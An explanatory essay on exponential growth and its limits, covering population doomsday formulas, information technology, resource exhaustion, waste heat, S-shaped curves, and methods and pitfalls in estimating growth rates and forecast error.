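| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 2007 | 9.5 | 6.6 |
| 2024 | 76 | 8.2 |
| 2026 | 470 | 8.3 |

The formula predicted world population well for about thirty years, and if anything its predictions were too low. In 1987 Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, still has the population ahead of the formula in 1994, while the historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), dates the start of the shortfall to around 1993.

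The growth rate had started falling long before that. *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026) reports that it peaked in 1963 at over 2% a year and had fallen below 1% by 2020. The formula gives about 1.6% for 1963 and 15% for 2020. Because the population grew faster than the formula in the 1960s, its total moved ahead, and the formula did not catch up until the 1990s. Anyone comparing only the totals would therefore have noticed the change three decades late.

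Von Foerster and his colleagues' formula has the population doubling fewer than five times between the time of Christ and 1958, then infinitely many times in the next 68 years. They considered their forecast modest because it reached only 4% beyond the last data point in years, but it was an enormous extrapolation in doublings. The formula also fails for the distant past, as they pointed out, because it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

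Cohen objects that von Foerster made no allowance for the possibility that "people might choose to have fewer children". That is true of the equation, but the article ended by proposing a "peoplo-stat" that would cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. According to MacEachern, the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was then, without any such device. The United Nations expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

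### Information technology

Better computers help people build better computers, so information technology is a natural place to look for a p above 1. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) looked at six measures: data stored per unit of volume, data sent per second, calculations per second, and each of these three per dollar. Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century, with technologies such as punch cards and mechanical calculators, and all six include only record-breaking performances. An earlier analysis of the same data had assumed a constant growth rate for each series.

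Nagy and colleagues fitted a curve with a free shape parameter λ, which equals 1 − p in the notation used here. They also allowed for correlated errors between neighbouring data points, which often occur in time series. In all six cases λ was below zero by a statistically significant margin, so p was above 1. Doubling times had been shrinking for a century or more.

A curve made of two exponentials, with a slower rate before some break and a faster one after it, fitted about as well as the hyperbola, so they did not conclude that the growth was hyperbolic. On a score that penalises extra parameters, the two-exponential curve did slightly better in five cases out of six, but the differences were too small to choose between them. The curves lie close together over the years with data and diverge widely afterwards. The dates at which the hyperbola reaches infinity were too uncertain to be useful.

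A record series, like a sum of exponentials, can bend upward without any feedback from size. It tracks the best-performing technology at each point, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and steepens whenever a faster-improving one becomes the best. Rejecting a single exponential over the whole period therefore seems justified, but it provides little evidence about whether p is above 1 within any one technology.

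Later data did not continue the acceleration. Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, found that calculations per dollar were still growing with a roughly constant doubling time. Processor clock speeds had stopped improving exponentially in 2004. Memory chips were taking longer to double in capacity. Their capacity had quadrupled every three years for two decades, then doubled every two years from 1998, and then doubled only once between 2006 and 2010. The price of hard-disk storage had fallen exponentially for about thirty years until floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices then rose for a while and stayed comparatively flat afterward.

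## What ends exponential growth

Clock speeds and disk prices stopped following exponential curves within a few decades. Any physical quantity must eventually do the same, and compound growth makes this happen much sooner than the size of the supply would suggest. Growth usually slows long before the supply runs out, because of factors such as crowding, rising costs or a shortage of people who have not yet joined.

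### How long a finite supply lasts

Suppose people use C tons of a resource this year, the remaining stock is R tons, and use grows at the continuous rate r. By the earlier formula for a growing flow, total use by year T is (C/r)·(e^(rT) − 1). The stock is gone when this total equals R, and solving for T gives

T = (1/r)·ln(1 + r·R/C).

If use of a finite stock grows exponentially, the stock runs out after T = ln(kR/C + 1)/k years, where R is the size of the stock, C is current annual use and k is the annual growth rate. The physicist Albert Bartlett (1978), in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis*, called T the exponential expiration time. The ratio R/C is the number of years the stock would last at constant use. A supply that would last 1,000 years at constant use lasts about 79 years if use grows 5% a year, because ln(0.05 × 1,000 + 1)/0.05 ≈ 79.

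| Years of supply at constant use | Years at 1% growth | Years at 2% growth | Years at 5% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69 | 55 | 36 |
| 1,000 | 240 | 152 | 79 |
| 10,000 | 462 | 265 | 124 |
| 1,000,000 | 921 | 495 | 216 |

Because the time to exhaustion depends on the logarithm of a term containing the stock R, doubling the stock adds at most one doubling time of use, which is 14 years at 5% annual growth. Bartlett illustrates this with bacteria that divide once a minute. One cell goes into a bottle at 11:00 and the bottle is full at noon. It was half full at 11:59 and only 3% full at 11:55. Three more bottles of the same size would last until 12:02.

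Bartlett states that the formula assumes use grows at a constant rate until the last ton is gone and then drops to zero. Real users would cut back as the price rose, so T is the longest that growth at rate r could last, and the stock may last much longer. The formula also works for shrinking use. If use of a 1,000-year supply falls by 0.1% a year or more, the supply never runs out.

In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026), Robert Nachtrieb of MIT and Steven Smith of the rocket company Blue Origin applied the formula to the world's energy. The coal, oil, natural gas and uranium resources they list would last about 1,000 years at present energy use, or 115 years at 3% growth. The oceans' deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that could fuel fusion reactors, would last 25 billion years at constant use but about 680 years at 3% growth. At that growth rate, a fuel supply some 25 million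 times larger lasts about six times as long.

They also calculate that energy use growing at 15% a year, the recent growth rate of AI's power demand, would exhaust the deuterium in about 150 years. That rate is a poor guide to total energy use, since by their figure AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024.

### Energy, heat and atoms

Renewable energy has no stock to exhaust, but only a limited amount arrives each year. World energy use has grown by 2% to 3% a year over the past century. In *Limits to economic growth* (2022), the physicist Tom Murphy projects this growth forward at 2.3% a year, or about tenfold per century. Starting from 18 terawatts today, energy use would pass all the sunlight reaching the Earth in about 400 years and the entire output of the Sun in 1,300. After another 1,100 years it would pass the output of all 100 billion stars in the Milky Way, most of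 which would still be out of reach because even light takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

On Earth, heat would stop the growth first. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space. In a steady state the outgoing radiation balances the absorbed sunlight plus the waste heat:

4σT⁴ = F·(1 − a) + p·e^(rt).

Here T is the temperature in kelvins, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, F is the incoming sunlight (1,360 watts per square metre), a is the fraction reflected (about 0.29), and p is present human energy use (about 0.1 watts per square metre). Murphy adds 33 degrees to the result for the greenhouse effect. Waste heat is now about a ten-thousandth of the sunlight term. If energy use grows tenfold per century, waste heat equals the sunlight term in roughly 400 years, and the average surface temperature reaches the boiling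 point of water soon afterwards.

The climate equation is crude, but the date does not depend much on it. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) replaces the boiling point with the 10% to 21% increase in sunlight at which detailed climate models predict a runaway greenhouse effect, and puts the limit about 300 years away. Blocking sunlight would delay the limit only slightly, because the waste heat keeps growing. Slower growth, or moving power generation or industry into space, would avoid it.

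Murphy uses the calculation to illustrate what cannot happen, and notes that energy growth has already slowed over the past 50 years. Even a long record of steady growth does not guarantee that it will continue. According to Do the Math's *Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011), US energy use had grown by about 2.9% a year since 1650. That is about fifteen doublings, and fifteen more would be impossible on Earth.

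If economic output depends on matter, it can similarly outgrow the galaxy. Holden Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On* (2021), supposes that the world economy grows 2% a year for 8,200 years, which would multiply it by 1.02^8200, or about 3 × 10^70. He estimates that the Milky Way has about 5 × 10^69 atoms by dividing a high estimate of its mass by the mass of a hydrogen atom, the lightest kind. Nobody could travel beyond the galaxy in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's.

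### Whether value can grow without matter or energy

Economists reply that gross domestic product (GDP) is the amount of goods and services multiplied by their prices, not a physical quantity, so it can rise when people use the same materials better or buy things that need fewer of them. Abbot and Malani give the example of television, which lets a basketball game on one court entertain far more people than fit around it. A new pill that prevented dementia would add enormous value while using very little energy.

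Their accounting starts from an identity. Energy use equals population times income per person, divided by output per unit of energy. In growth rates,

energy growth = population growth + income growth − growth in output per unit of energy.

From 1965 to 2020, energy use grew 2.07% a year. Population growth contributed 1.54 points and growth in income per person 1.73 points, while improvements in output per unit of energy subtracted 1.20 points. If population and energy use were flat, income per person could still grow 1.2% a year, about 70% of its historical pace, as long as output per unit of energy kept improving at the same rate.

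Murphy doubts that the economy can keep growing once physical resource use stops growing. Efficiency gains are limited, since electric motors are already 80% to 90% efficient and light-emitting diodes (LEDs) are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light. He also argues from prices. If resource use stopped growing when half the economy depended on it, while total output kept growing 2.3% a year, physical goods would fall to 5% of the economy after a century and 0.5% after two. Food and energy would then be almost free, which Murphy finds absurd because one person could buy up the whole supply and raise the price.

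The price argument is weaker than it looks because the price of a fixed supply can rise along with incomes, so its share of spending need not fall. Growth then continues at a lower rate, because only the rest of the economy is expanding. It stops only if scarce goods take up nearly all spending, which would happen if other goods were poor substitutes for them. Abbot and Malani estimate that energy currently accounts for about 2% of output. Their main model assumes that this share stays fixed however scarce energy becomes, which favours the economists' side.

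They used the model to ask when waste heat would become unbearable if output kept growing at recent rates and greater energy use made up for any shortfall in innovation. The answer depends on a parameter β, which measures how much harder new ideas become to find as old ones accumulate. With β at 0.9 the limit never arrives. At 1 it is more than a thousand years away, at 1.1 under 200 years, and at 2.5 under 100 years. The median of the published estimates across industries is 2.5, so the limit is distant or absent only if β is well below what the evidence suggests. The early dates are also unreliable, because with an energy share of only 2%, energy use in the model has to rise by about 65% to add 1% to output, and a real economy short of ideas would probably grow more slowly instead.

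*Past production constrains current energy demands* (2020) raises a different objection. It finds that the ratio between the world's energy use and its accumulated output has been nearly constant, and argues that efficiency gains therefore speed up energy use. This is a reason to doubt that energy use will level off by itself. But the ratio can hardly hold once energy use is flat, because an exactly constant ratio would then mean that accumulated output had stopped rising and the world was producing nothing.

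The economists' reply becomes much harder to accept over thousands of years. In a follow-up, *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky imagines that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as a year of today's world output, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person who enjoys a year of such seconds. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so this economy is about 3 × 10^77 times today's, and 2% growth reaches it in some 9,000 years. (Karnofsky uses 3 × 10^8 seconds, a mistake that moves the date by only a little over a century.) Another 1,200 years of growth would require each person's year to become 20 billion times better. He does not claim to prove this impossible, only that nobody has a good reason to expect it. Even *This can go on*, a reply to his first essay, agrees that 2% for 8,200 years is too high.

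So the reply holds up well for the coming decades and may hold for some centuries. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) makes a similar point about much faster growth. It accepts that physics must eventually stop growth, but finds the fundamental limits too distant to prevent a surge this century.

The reply also applies only to value. Abbot and Malani concede that population is different, because at 1% growth a year the mass of human bodies would equal the mass of the Earth in about 3,000 years. Growth in anything else people count, such as cars, chips or users, is limited too.

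### A brake that tightens gradually: the logistic curve

Long before a physical limit, growth itself tends to set off balancing feedback. Nachtrieb and Smith list several brakes on AI's energy demand, including dearer electricity, more efficient hardware and a shortage of human-written text for training. (Their own simulation leaves them out and holds the growth rates constant.)

The simplest model of such a brake lets the proportional growth rate fall in proportion to the share of capacity already used:

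dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/K).

K is the ceiling, or carrying capacity. The percentage growth rate falls to 90% of its initial value when the quantity reaches 10% of the ceiling, to half at 50%, and to a tenth at 90%.

The equation has a neat solution. Consider the ratio of used to unused capacity, x/(K − x). Its proportional growth rate is

(dx/dt)/x + (dx/dt)/(K − x) = (dx/dt)·K / [x·(K − x)] = r.

So this ratio grows exponentially at the constant rate r, even while x itself levels off. Solving for x gives the logistic curve:

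x(t) = K / [1 + (K/x0 − 1)·e^(−rt)].

Pierre François Verhulst introduced the logistic curve in 1838. It was largely ignored until Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed rediscovered it in 1920, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Pearl Verhulst logistic process*.

The amount added per period is r·x·(1 − x/K), which is largest at x = K/2. The quantity reaches this inflection point at time (1/r)·ln(K/x0 − 1). The curve is symmetric about this point, so getting from 10% to 50% of the ceiling takes 2.2/r, a little over three initial doubling times, and getting from 50% to 90% takes equally long.

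In the logistic model of a service that spreads by invitation, growth per member falls linearly as more people join, because more invitations go to existing members. If members invite people at random and 30% of the possible users have already joined, 30% of the invitations are wasted. But people do not invite at random, and the keenest tend to join first, so real growth may slow earlier or later than the model predicts. For tumours, *Classical Mathematical Models for Description and Prediction of Experimental Tumor Growth* interprets the same formula as competition between cells for nutrients or space.

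### A platform with a billion possible users

Suppose a platform has 5 million users, is doubling every year, and could reach at most 1 billion people. In the logistic model, the growth rate r is ln 2 per year, so the number of users would double every year without that limit.

| Year | Exponential, millions | Logistic, millions | Logistic growth over the year | Logistic below exponential by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
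| 0 | 5 | 5 | | 0% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 99% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 98% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 40 | 39 | 96% | 3% |
| 4 | 80 | 74 | 93% | 7% |
| 5 | 160 | 139 | 86% | 13% |
| 6 | 320 | 243 | 76% | 24% |
| 7 | 640 | 391 | 61% | 39% |
| 8 | 1,280 | 563 | 44% | 56% |
| 9 | 2,560 | 720 | 28% | 72% |
| 10 | 5,120 | 837 | 16% | 84% |

If E is the exponential value in millions, the logistic value is E × 1,000/(995 + E). The logistic curve is 10% below the exponential when E is 116 million, after about four and a half years, with just over a tenth of the market signed up. It is 50% below after about 7.6 years, when the exponential has just passed the whole market of 1 billion and the logistic curve is near its inflection point of 500 million.

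Either curve gives a usable forecast over the first four years, an intermediate horizon that contains four doublings. The exponential overstates the result by only 7.5% at that point, but its forecast for year 10 from the same data would be too high by a factor of six.

In the early years, misjudging the ceiling matters less than you might expect. Doubling the market from 1 billion to 2 billion people would delay the 10% gap by about one doubling time, or about one year. It would also be hard to tell from the early data which ceiling is right.

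Absolute numbers can also mislead. The platform adds 105 million users in year 6, 148 million in year 7 and 171 million in year 8, so the company could report record growth three years in a row while the growth rate falls from 76% to 44%.

### Curves that bend elsewhere

Other S-shaped curves slow down at different points. In the Gompertz curve, the proportional growth rate is α·ln(K/x), where α is a constant, x is the current size and K is the ceiling, so this rate falls from the start. The table shows the growth rate at various shares of the ceiling, relative to the rate at 1%.

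| Share of ceiling reached | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 91% | 50% |
| 37% | 64% | 22% |
| 50% | 51% | 15% |
| 90% | 10% | 2% |

A Gompertz curve has no long, nearly exponential phase. Its inflection point is at 1/e of the ceiling, about 37%, and it then approaches the ceiling slowly. For the platform with 5 million users, a Gompertz curve with the same initial growth rate gives 64 million users after five years and 239 million after ten, compared with 139 million and 837 million on the logistic curve. Forecasts that use the same initial growth rate and ceiling can differ by a factor of three or more at year 10, depending on the curve.

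Benjamin Gompertz devised the Gompertz formula for human mortality. *Biological and statistical interpretation of size-at-age, mixed-effects models of growth* explains that biologists later used it for growth because it fitted many species, which makes its parameters hard to interpret. *Understanding patient-derived tumor organoid growth* gives two versions of the formula, one in which the growth rate decays exponentially with time and one in which it falls with size. Both give exactly the same curve, so a good fit cannot show whether a tumour slows because it is old or because it is large. Removing half of the tumour could show this, because the remainder would grow faster if size were the cause.

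The curve fits some species well, but not all. *Aging, Maturation and Growth of Sauropodomorph Dinosaurs* fitted it to growth records from fossil bones, and for every animal the fit gave either no estimates or biologically unrealistic ones.

The Bass curve describes first purchases of a new product. Frank Bass presented it in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). Let F be the fraction of eventual buyers who have already bought. In the notation of *Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model*,

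dF/dt = (p + q·F)·(1 − F).

The coefficient p covers people who buy independently of others, perhaps because of advertising, and q covers those who imitate earlier buyers. When p = 0, the equation is logistic. When p is above zero, independent buyers dominate at first, much as users gained through advertising do in a service with a fixed advertising budget. Proportional growth is then highest at launch and falls towards q as imitators come to dominate.

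First purchases per year peak when F = 1/2 − p/(2q). *Product Adoption and Diffusion* gives typical values of 0.0007 to 0.03 for p and 0.38 to 0.53 for q, so the peak comes when 46% to 50% of the market has bought. It also reports that sales take an average of 16 years to peak in developed countries and 19 in developing ones.

The number of owners keeps rising after sales peak, but sales other than replacements fall towards zero. A manufacturer that sells one machine per household can see its sales shrink while half the households still lack one. Bass tested the model on eleven consumer durables and found that it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well from historical data. According to the technical note *The Bass Model*, applying the model to a new product requires either a few periods of actual sales or a similar older product whose adoption pattern is known.

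### Overshoot when the brake acts late

All these curves approach the ceiling smoothly because the constraint on growth responds immediately to the current size. Many real constraints act after a delay. Factories ordered during a boom can open after it has ended, and children born when food was plentiful still need food twenty years later.

The next table shows a population that would double each year without crowding, in a habitat that can support 100. The growth rate depends on the current population in one column and on the population a year earlier in the other. The population was 5 before the start.

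| Year | Brake responds at once | Brake responds a year late |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 19 | 20 |
| 2 | 34 | 37 |
| 3 | 57 | 67 |
| 4 | 81 | 109 |
| 5 | 97 | 145 |
| 6 | 100 | 132 |
| 7 | 100 | 73 |
| 8 | 100 | 49 |
| 9 | 100 | 63 |

In year 4 the delayed population has already passed its ceiling of 100, but its growth rate still depends on the previous year's population of 67, so it keeps growing. For the same reason, it later keeps shrinking for a year or two after it drops below 100, then passes 100 again in year 11. Whether the population overshoots depends on how much it can grow during the delay. At 20% growth a year instead of 100%, the same one-year delay causes no overshoot.

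Updating a population in separate steps also builds in a delay, since the population can't respond until the next step. ThatsMaths' *The Logistic Map* (2023) gives the standard version, x(n+1) = r·x(n)·(1 − x(n)), where x is the population as a share of its maximum. For r between 1 and 3, the population settles at a steady value. Above 3 it alternates between high and low values, and above about 3.57 it mostly varies without a repeating pattern.

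A population that overshoots its carrying capacity collapses when it destroys the resource that set the limit. If too many sheep eat the grass down to the roots, the pasture supports fewer sheep than before, and the flock falls well below the old carrying capacity. Using up a stored resource can also lead to collapse. A city that pumps groundwater faster than rain replaces it can grow past the size that rain alone would support, until the wells run dry.

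*The Limits to Growth* (1972), which Donella Meadows co-wrote, applied this reasoning to the whole world with a model of population, food, industry, resources and pollution. Murphy reports that most runs ended in a significant collapse before 2100, often around mid-century, because the effects of pollution and depletion appeared decades after their causes. He adds that comparisons with actual data have found no significant departure from the runs that collapse and have ruled out the report's best-case equilibrium. These comparisons give only limited support to the collapse runs, because a run that will collapse looks like ordinary growth until shortly before it turns down, and the equilibrium needed strict limits on industry and births from 1975, which the world never adopted. Critics cited by Abbot and Malani object that the model ignored improvements in productivity. Delayed feedback is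 a sound mechanism, but its strength in the world economy is unsettled.

### Raising the ceiling

A ceiling often depends on one technology or one market, and a new technology can raise it. Suppose the platform has reached 900 million of its billion possible users, and its growth rate has dropped to a tenth of the initial rate, about 7% a year. Then cheap phones bring two billion more people within reach. In the logistic equation, 1 − x/K jumps from 0.1 to 0.7. Although members are no better at recruiting than before, growth rises to about 62% a year, and the platform starts a second S-curve on top of the first.

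Bacteria do something similar in a flask with two sugars. They grow on one until it runs out, pause while they adjust their chemistry, and then grow on the other.

A series of S-curves can look like a single exponential over a long period. If each new technology raises the ceiling tenfold and a new one arrives every century, long-run growth averages 2.3% a year, even though every individual curve flattens. In Murphy's example, light per watt improved very roughly tenfold per century as candles gave way to gas lamps, incandescent bulbs, halogen and fluorescent lamps, and then LEDs. But if that trend continued, it would pass the theoretical maximum for white light before 2100, and that limit applies to every lamp technology.

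The overall trend stays exponential only if successors keep arriving on time, each with a large enough improvement. The growth of the current technology doesn't guarantee this. For energy, Murphy notes that nobody has identified a new source in the last 50 years. Other resources are more encouraging. By Abbot and Malani's figures, land use rose only 0.07% a year between 1960 and 2016, while output per unit of land rose 3.85% a year. Aluminium use grew 4.6% a year, much faster than energy use. People often find substitutes, but we can't tell from the record for materials how soon the next one will come or how high its ceiling will be.

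## Measuring a growth rate and its forecast error

The curves in the last section are smooth and have known growth rates. With real data, we have to estimate the growth rate from numbers that bad winters, reporting delays and chance have pushed off the curve. Random variation also lowers the growth that a typical history shows.

### Average growth and typical growth

Random variation in a growing quantity often scales with its size. A large shop, for example, loses more customers in a bad month than a small one does. Such variation is called multiplicative noise. Ole Peters of the London Mathematical Laboratory uses a bet on a fair coin to show how much the average player's wealth can differ from the typical player's. Heads multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6, the same factors as in the good and bad years of the fluctuating population described earlier. The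 table shows the results for many players who each start with $100.

| Rounds | Average wealth | Median wealth | Players ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $163 | $59 | 38% |
| 50 | $1,147 | $7.18 | 24% |
| 100 | $13,150 | $0.52 | 14% |

As with that population, the average grows 5% a round while the median shrinks by about 5%. After 100 rounds, more than half of the expected money belongs to players who threw at least 71 heads, and about one player in 60,000 does that. A group of a thousand players would probably include nobody that lucky, so the group's average would fall far short of $13,150.

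Average and typical growth differ because gains and losses multiply. A rise by a fraction s and a fall by the same fraction leave (1 + s)(1 − s) = 1 − s² of the original amount. That is a loss of s² over two periods, or about s²/2 per period, although the average change is zero. Since s² is the variance of the change, typical growth is roughly the average growth minus half the variance. In the coin bet the average change is 5% and s is 0.45, so typical growth is about 0.05 − 0.10, or −5%. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) finds more generally that fluctuations which leave the expected value unchanged still reduce growth over a long time.

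In continuous time, the standard model of this process is geometric Brownian motion:

dx = x·(μ dt + σ dW).

Here μ is the mean growth rate, σ² is the variance of growth per unit of time, and W is a random path whose steps average zero. The solution is

x(t) = x0·e^((μ − σ²/2)t + σW(t)).

W is equally likely to be above or below zero, so the median is x0·e^((μ − σ²/2)t). The mean is x0·e^(μt), because a few very high paths pull it up. Peters and Klein (2012), in *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion*, simulated μ = 0.05 and σ² = 0.2, which nearly matches the coin bet. With these values, the mean grows at 5% and the median shrinks at 5%.

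They also found that averaging over many paths delays the problem but does not remove it. They proved that the average of any fixed number of paths eventually grows at the lower rate, μ − σ²/2. In their simulations of up to 1,024 paths, each doubling of the number of paths delayed the average's clear drift from the 5% curve by only about 2.7 units of time.

Sharing risk as it arises works better. Peters simulated people who repeatedly face a 5% chance of losing 95% of their wealth. The expected loss is 4.75% of wealth a round, but someone who bears the risk alone loses about 14% a round over the long run. Five people who insured one another whenever doing so raised their long-run growth ended up much wealthier than five who looked only at expected wealth and never bought insurance.

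Anyone measuring growth usually has a single history, such as one country's population or one firm's sales. The series' long-run growth rate estimates μ − σ²/2. The average of its yearly percentage changes estimates μ and overstates how fast the series has compounded.

### Three estimates from one set of data

Suppose a shop sells 100 units in its first year, then 140, 230, 300, 500 and 520. There are three common ways to attach a growth rate to these numbers:

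- Take the logarithm of each value, draw the least-squares straight line through the results, and convert its slope r into the yearly rate e^r − 1.
- Search directly for the exponential curve with the smallest sum of squared errors in units sold.
- Use only the end points: (520/100)^(1/5) − 1. This is the compound annual growth rate.

| Year | Units sold | Line through logarithms | Direct fit | End points only |
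|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 104 | 123 | 100 |
| 1 | 140 | 148 | 167 | 139 |
| 2 | 230 | 211 | 227 | 193 |
| 3 | 300 | 300 | 307 | 269 |
| 4 | 500 | 426 | 417 | 374 |
| 5 | 520 | 606 | 566 | 520 |
| Growth per year | | 42% | 36% | 39% |
| Forecast for year 10 | | 3,530 | 2,600 | 2,700 |

The average of the five yearly increases is 41%, but steady growth at that rate would have given 559 units in year 5.

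The methods give different results because they weight errors differently. A fit on the logarithmic scale gives a 10% miss the same weight in every year. The direct fit gives a 23-unit miss the same weight in every year, although 23 units is 23% of sales in year 0 and only 4% in year 5. The direct fit therefore follows the large, late values more closely and can match the early ones poorly. The end-point method does not use the four years in the middle.

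The slope of the line fitted to the logarithms is also an average of the yearly changes in the logarithm, but it gives more weight to the middle years. With six observations, the middle change gets a weight of 26% and the first and last changes get 14% each, whereas the end-point method gives every change 20%. Sales grew only 4% in the last year, so the fitted line, which gives that year less weight, produces a higher growth rate.

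Changing one value shows which method depends on what:

| | Original data | Last value 620, not 520 | First value 80, not 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line through logarithms | 42% | 46% | 47% |
| Direct fit | 36% | 42% | 37% |
| End points only | 39% | 44% | 45% |

The right choice depends on the noise. The logarithmic line suits errors that scale with the size of the quantity, while the direct fit suits errors that have the same absolute size throughout, as with an instrument that is always off by a few units. In a comment on *Trying to fit exponential data*, a post by the mathematician John D. Cook, a reader points out that a model with constant absolute errors can produce negative values, which make no sense for sales or populations. The end-point method is the best choice for one important kind of series, the random walk described below, even though it looks crude.

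### A high R-squared proves little

A high R-squared, the share of the variance in the data that a fitted curve accounts for, is weak evidence that a growth rate is constant, though people often cite it to defend an exponential fit. Almost any rising series gives a high one. The company in the first section that starts with a million customers and gains a million more each year grows linearly, yet an exponential fitted to the logarithms of its first ten yearly totals has an R-squared of 0.91 and a growth rate of 26% a year. Five years later the curve predicts 40 million customers, and the company has 15 million.

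R-squared can be substantial even when a series has no trend. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, studied random walks, in which each value is the last one plus a random step that averages zero. A straight line fitted to such a series has an R-squared of around 0.44, and more data does not lower it. The usual tests for a trend are also strongly biased towards finding one, because they assume that each year's deviation from the line is independent of the last. In a random walk, a value above the line this year will probably be followed by another above it next year.

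### Running totals hide their errors

Fitting a curve to a running total breaks the same assumption. If a clerk misses 50 cases in the third week of an epidemic, only one weekly count is wrong, but every total from then on is 50 too low. Totals also look smooth, because one odd week hardly changes a large sum. A fitting program that treats 39 weekly totals as independent will produce confidence intervals that are far too narrow.

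King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, used simulated epidemics with known parameters to measure how fitting a model to running totals affects its estimates. They generated 500 outbreaks of 39 weeks at each of three levels of reporting noise. They then fitted a standard epidemic model to the weekly counts and, separately, to the running totals, and estimated how many people each patient infects at the start, which sets the early growth rate.

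Both fits got this number about right on average, but the fits to running totals gave much narrower intervals. A 99% interval should contain the true value 99 times in 100, but those from running totals contained it only about 25 times in 100. The fits to running totals also greatly underestimated the reporting noise, so the model seemed to agree very well with the data.

*Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, a review, found the same pattern in 16 published estimates of that number for single countries. The 11 estimates from running totals had intervals about 85% narrower than the 5 from separate counts such as weekly cases. The models also differed in other ways, so the simulation is better evidence for the cause.

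If a stock is a running total of flows, the remedy is to fit the flows rather than the total. Fresh yearly counts, like those of the muskox, don't need this because each carries only its own counting error.

Separate counts can still mislead if chance affects the process itself. In *Estimating Initial Epidemic Growth Rates*, Ma, Dushoff and colleagues (2013) simulated 1,000 epidemics in a population of a million, with a true early growth rate of 12% a day. When the data included every case, the 95% intervals from every model they fitted contained the true rate far less than 95% of the time. The models treated all scatter as reporting error, but chance differences in a few early infections also change the size of everything that follows. When only 2% of cases were reported, reporting error made up most of the scatter, and the intervals became much more reliable.

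### The dates can set the answer

The shop's growth rate depends on which years go into the fit. A line fitted to the logarithms gives 49% a year for years 0 to 4, 42% for years 0 to 5, and 34% for years 2 to 5. A buyer or seller could therefore choose the years that favor them and still calculate the rate correctly.

Ma and colleagues tested this effect on a simulated epidemic by ending every fit at the peak and varying the starting date. The exponential model's estimate of the growth rate changed with the starting date and was always too low, because growth had already begun to slow. When they varied the end date instead, including more data also pulled the estimate away from the true early rate. They advise against using a pure exponential to estimate the early growth rate, and found that curves that level off did better.

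Start dates need the most care when someone chose them after seeing the data. A series that begins in an unusually bad year will show fast growth even if it only returns to normal. The simplest protection is to publish the growth rate estimated from several start dates. If the estimates differ widely, their spread is a better guide to the uncertainty than the interval from any one fit.

### A fixed trend or a random walk

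After a bad year, a series may return to its old path or carry on from its new, lower level. Let y be the logarithm of the quantity. The first possibility is a fixed trend,

y(t) = y0 + μt + e(t),

where e(t) is an error that affects one year only. The second is a random walk with drift,

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t),

where each shock n(t) becomes part of the starting point for the next year. Without noise both formulas give the same exponential.

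The fixed-trend and random-walk models give different forecasts when a series is off its trend line. The shop sold 520 units in year 5, 14% below the fitted line. If the trend is fixed, sales should return to the line in year 6, which means a 66% jump to 862. The random-walk forecast starts from 520 and adds 39%, which gives 723.

The end-point method is right for a random walk because the estimate of the drift is the average yearly change in y, and the middle values cancel when the changes are averaged. The average is (y(last) − y(first))/m, where m is the number of changes. The middle values do show how large the shocks are.

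The two models differ even more in how forecast error grows. For a random walk, the error in a forecast τ years ahead has two parts. The future shocks add up to a variance of τK², where K is the standard deviation of a single year's shock. The drift is uncertain too. Its estimate from m changes has variance K²/m, and the forecast multiplies that error by τ, which adds τ²K²/m. The total is

K²·(τ + τ²/m).

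For a fixed trend with errors of standard deviation σ and n observations, the variance is

σ²·[1 + 1/n + 12·(τ + (n−1)/2)² / (n(n²−1))].

Only the last term depends on the horizon, and it shrinks quickly as the record gets longer. The next table shows the factor by which a forecast is off when the error is one standard deviation. It assumes eleven yearly observations (so m is 10) and 10% noise in both cases.

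| Years ahead | Fixed trend | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 1.19 | 1.56 |
| 20 | 1.30 | 2.17 |

A forecast of 1,000 for year 20 would have a one-standard-deviation range of about 770 to 1,300 under the fixed trend and 460 to 2,170 under the random walk. Cook explains that an error that widens steadily on the logarithmic scale widens exponentially on the original scale.

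*Stochastic and deterministic trends*, a page from a forecasting textbook, fits both kinds of trend to yearly visitor numbers. Both fits give growth of 0.17 million visitors a year, but the one that assumes shocks persist has much wider forecast intervals. So a precise estimate of past growth does not guarantee a precise forecast.

Short records are seldom enough to show which model is right. Farmer and Lafond (2015) note in *How predictable is technological progress?* that most of their series, often 15 or 20 years long, are too short for the standard tests, so they compared the models by their forecasts instead.

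### Hold-out tests on technology costs

A hold-out test fits a model to the earlier part of a record and scores its forecasts on the later part. This is harder than matching the data used to fit the model. The largest tests of exponential trends use the costs of technologies, which often fall by a roughly constant percentage each year. This pattern generalises Moore's law, Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years.

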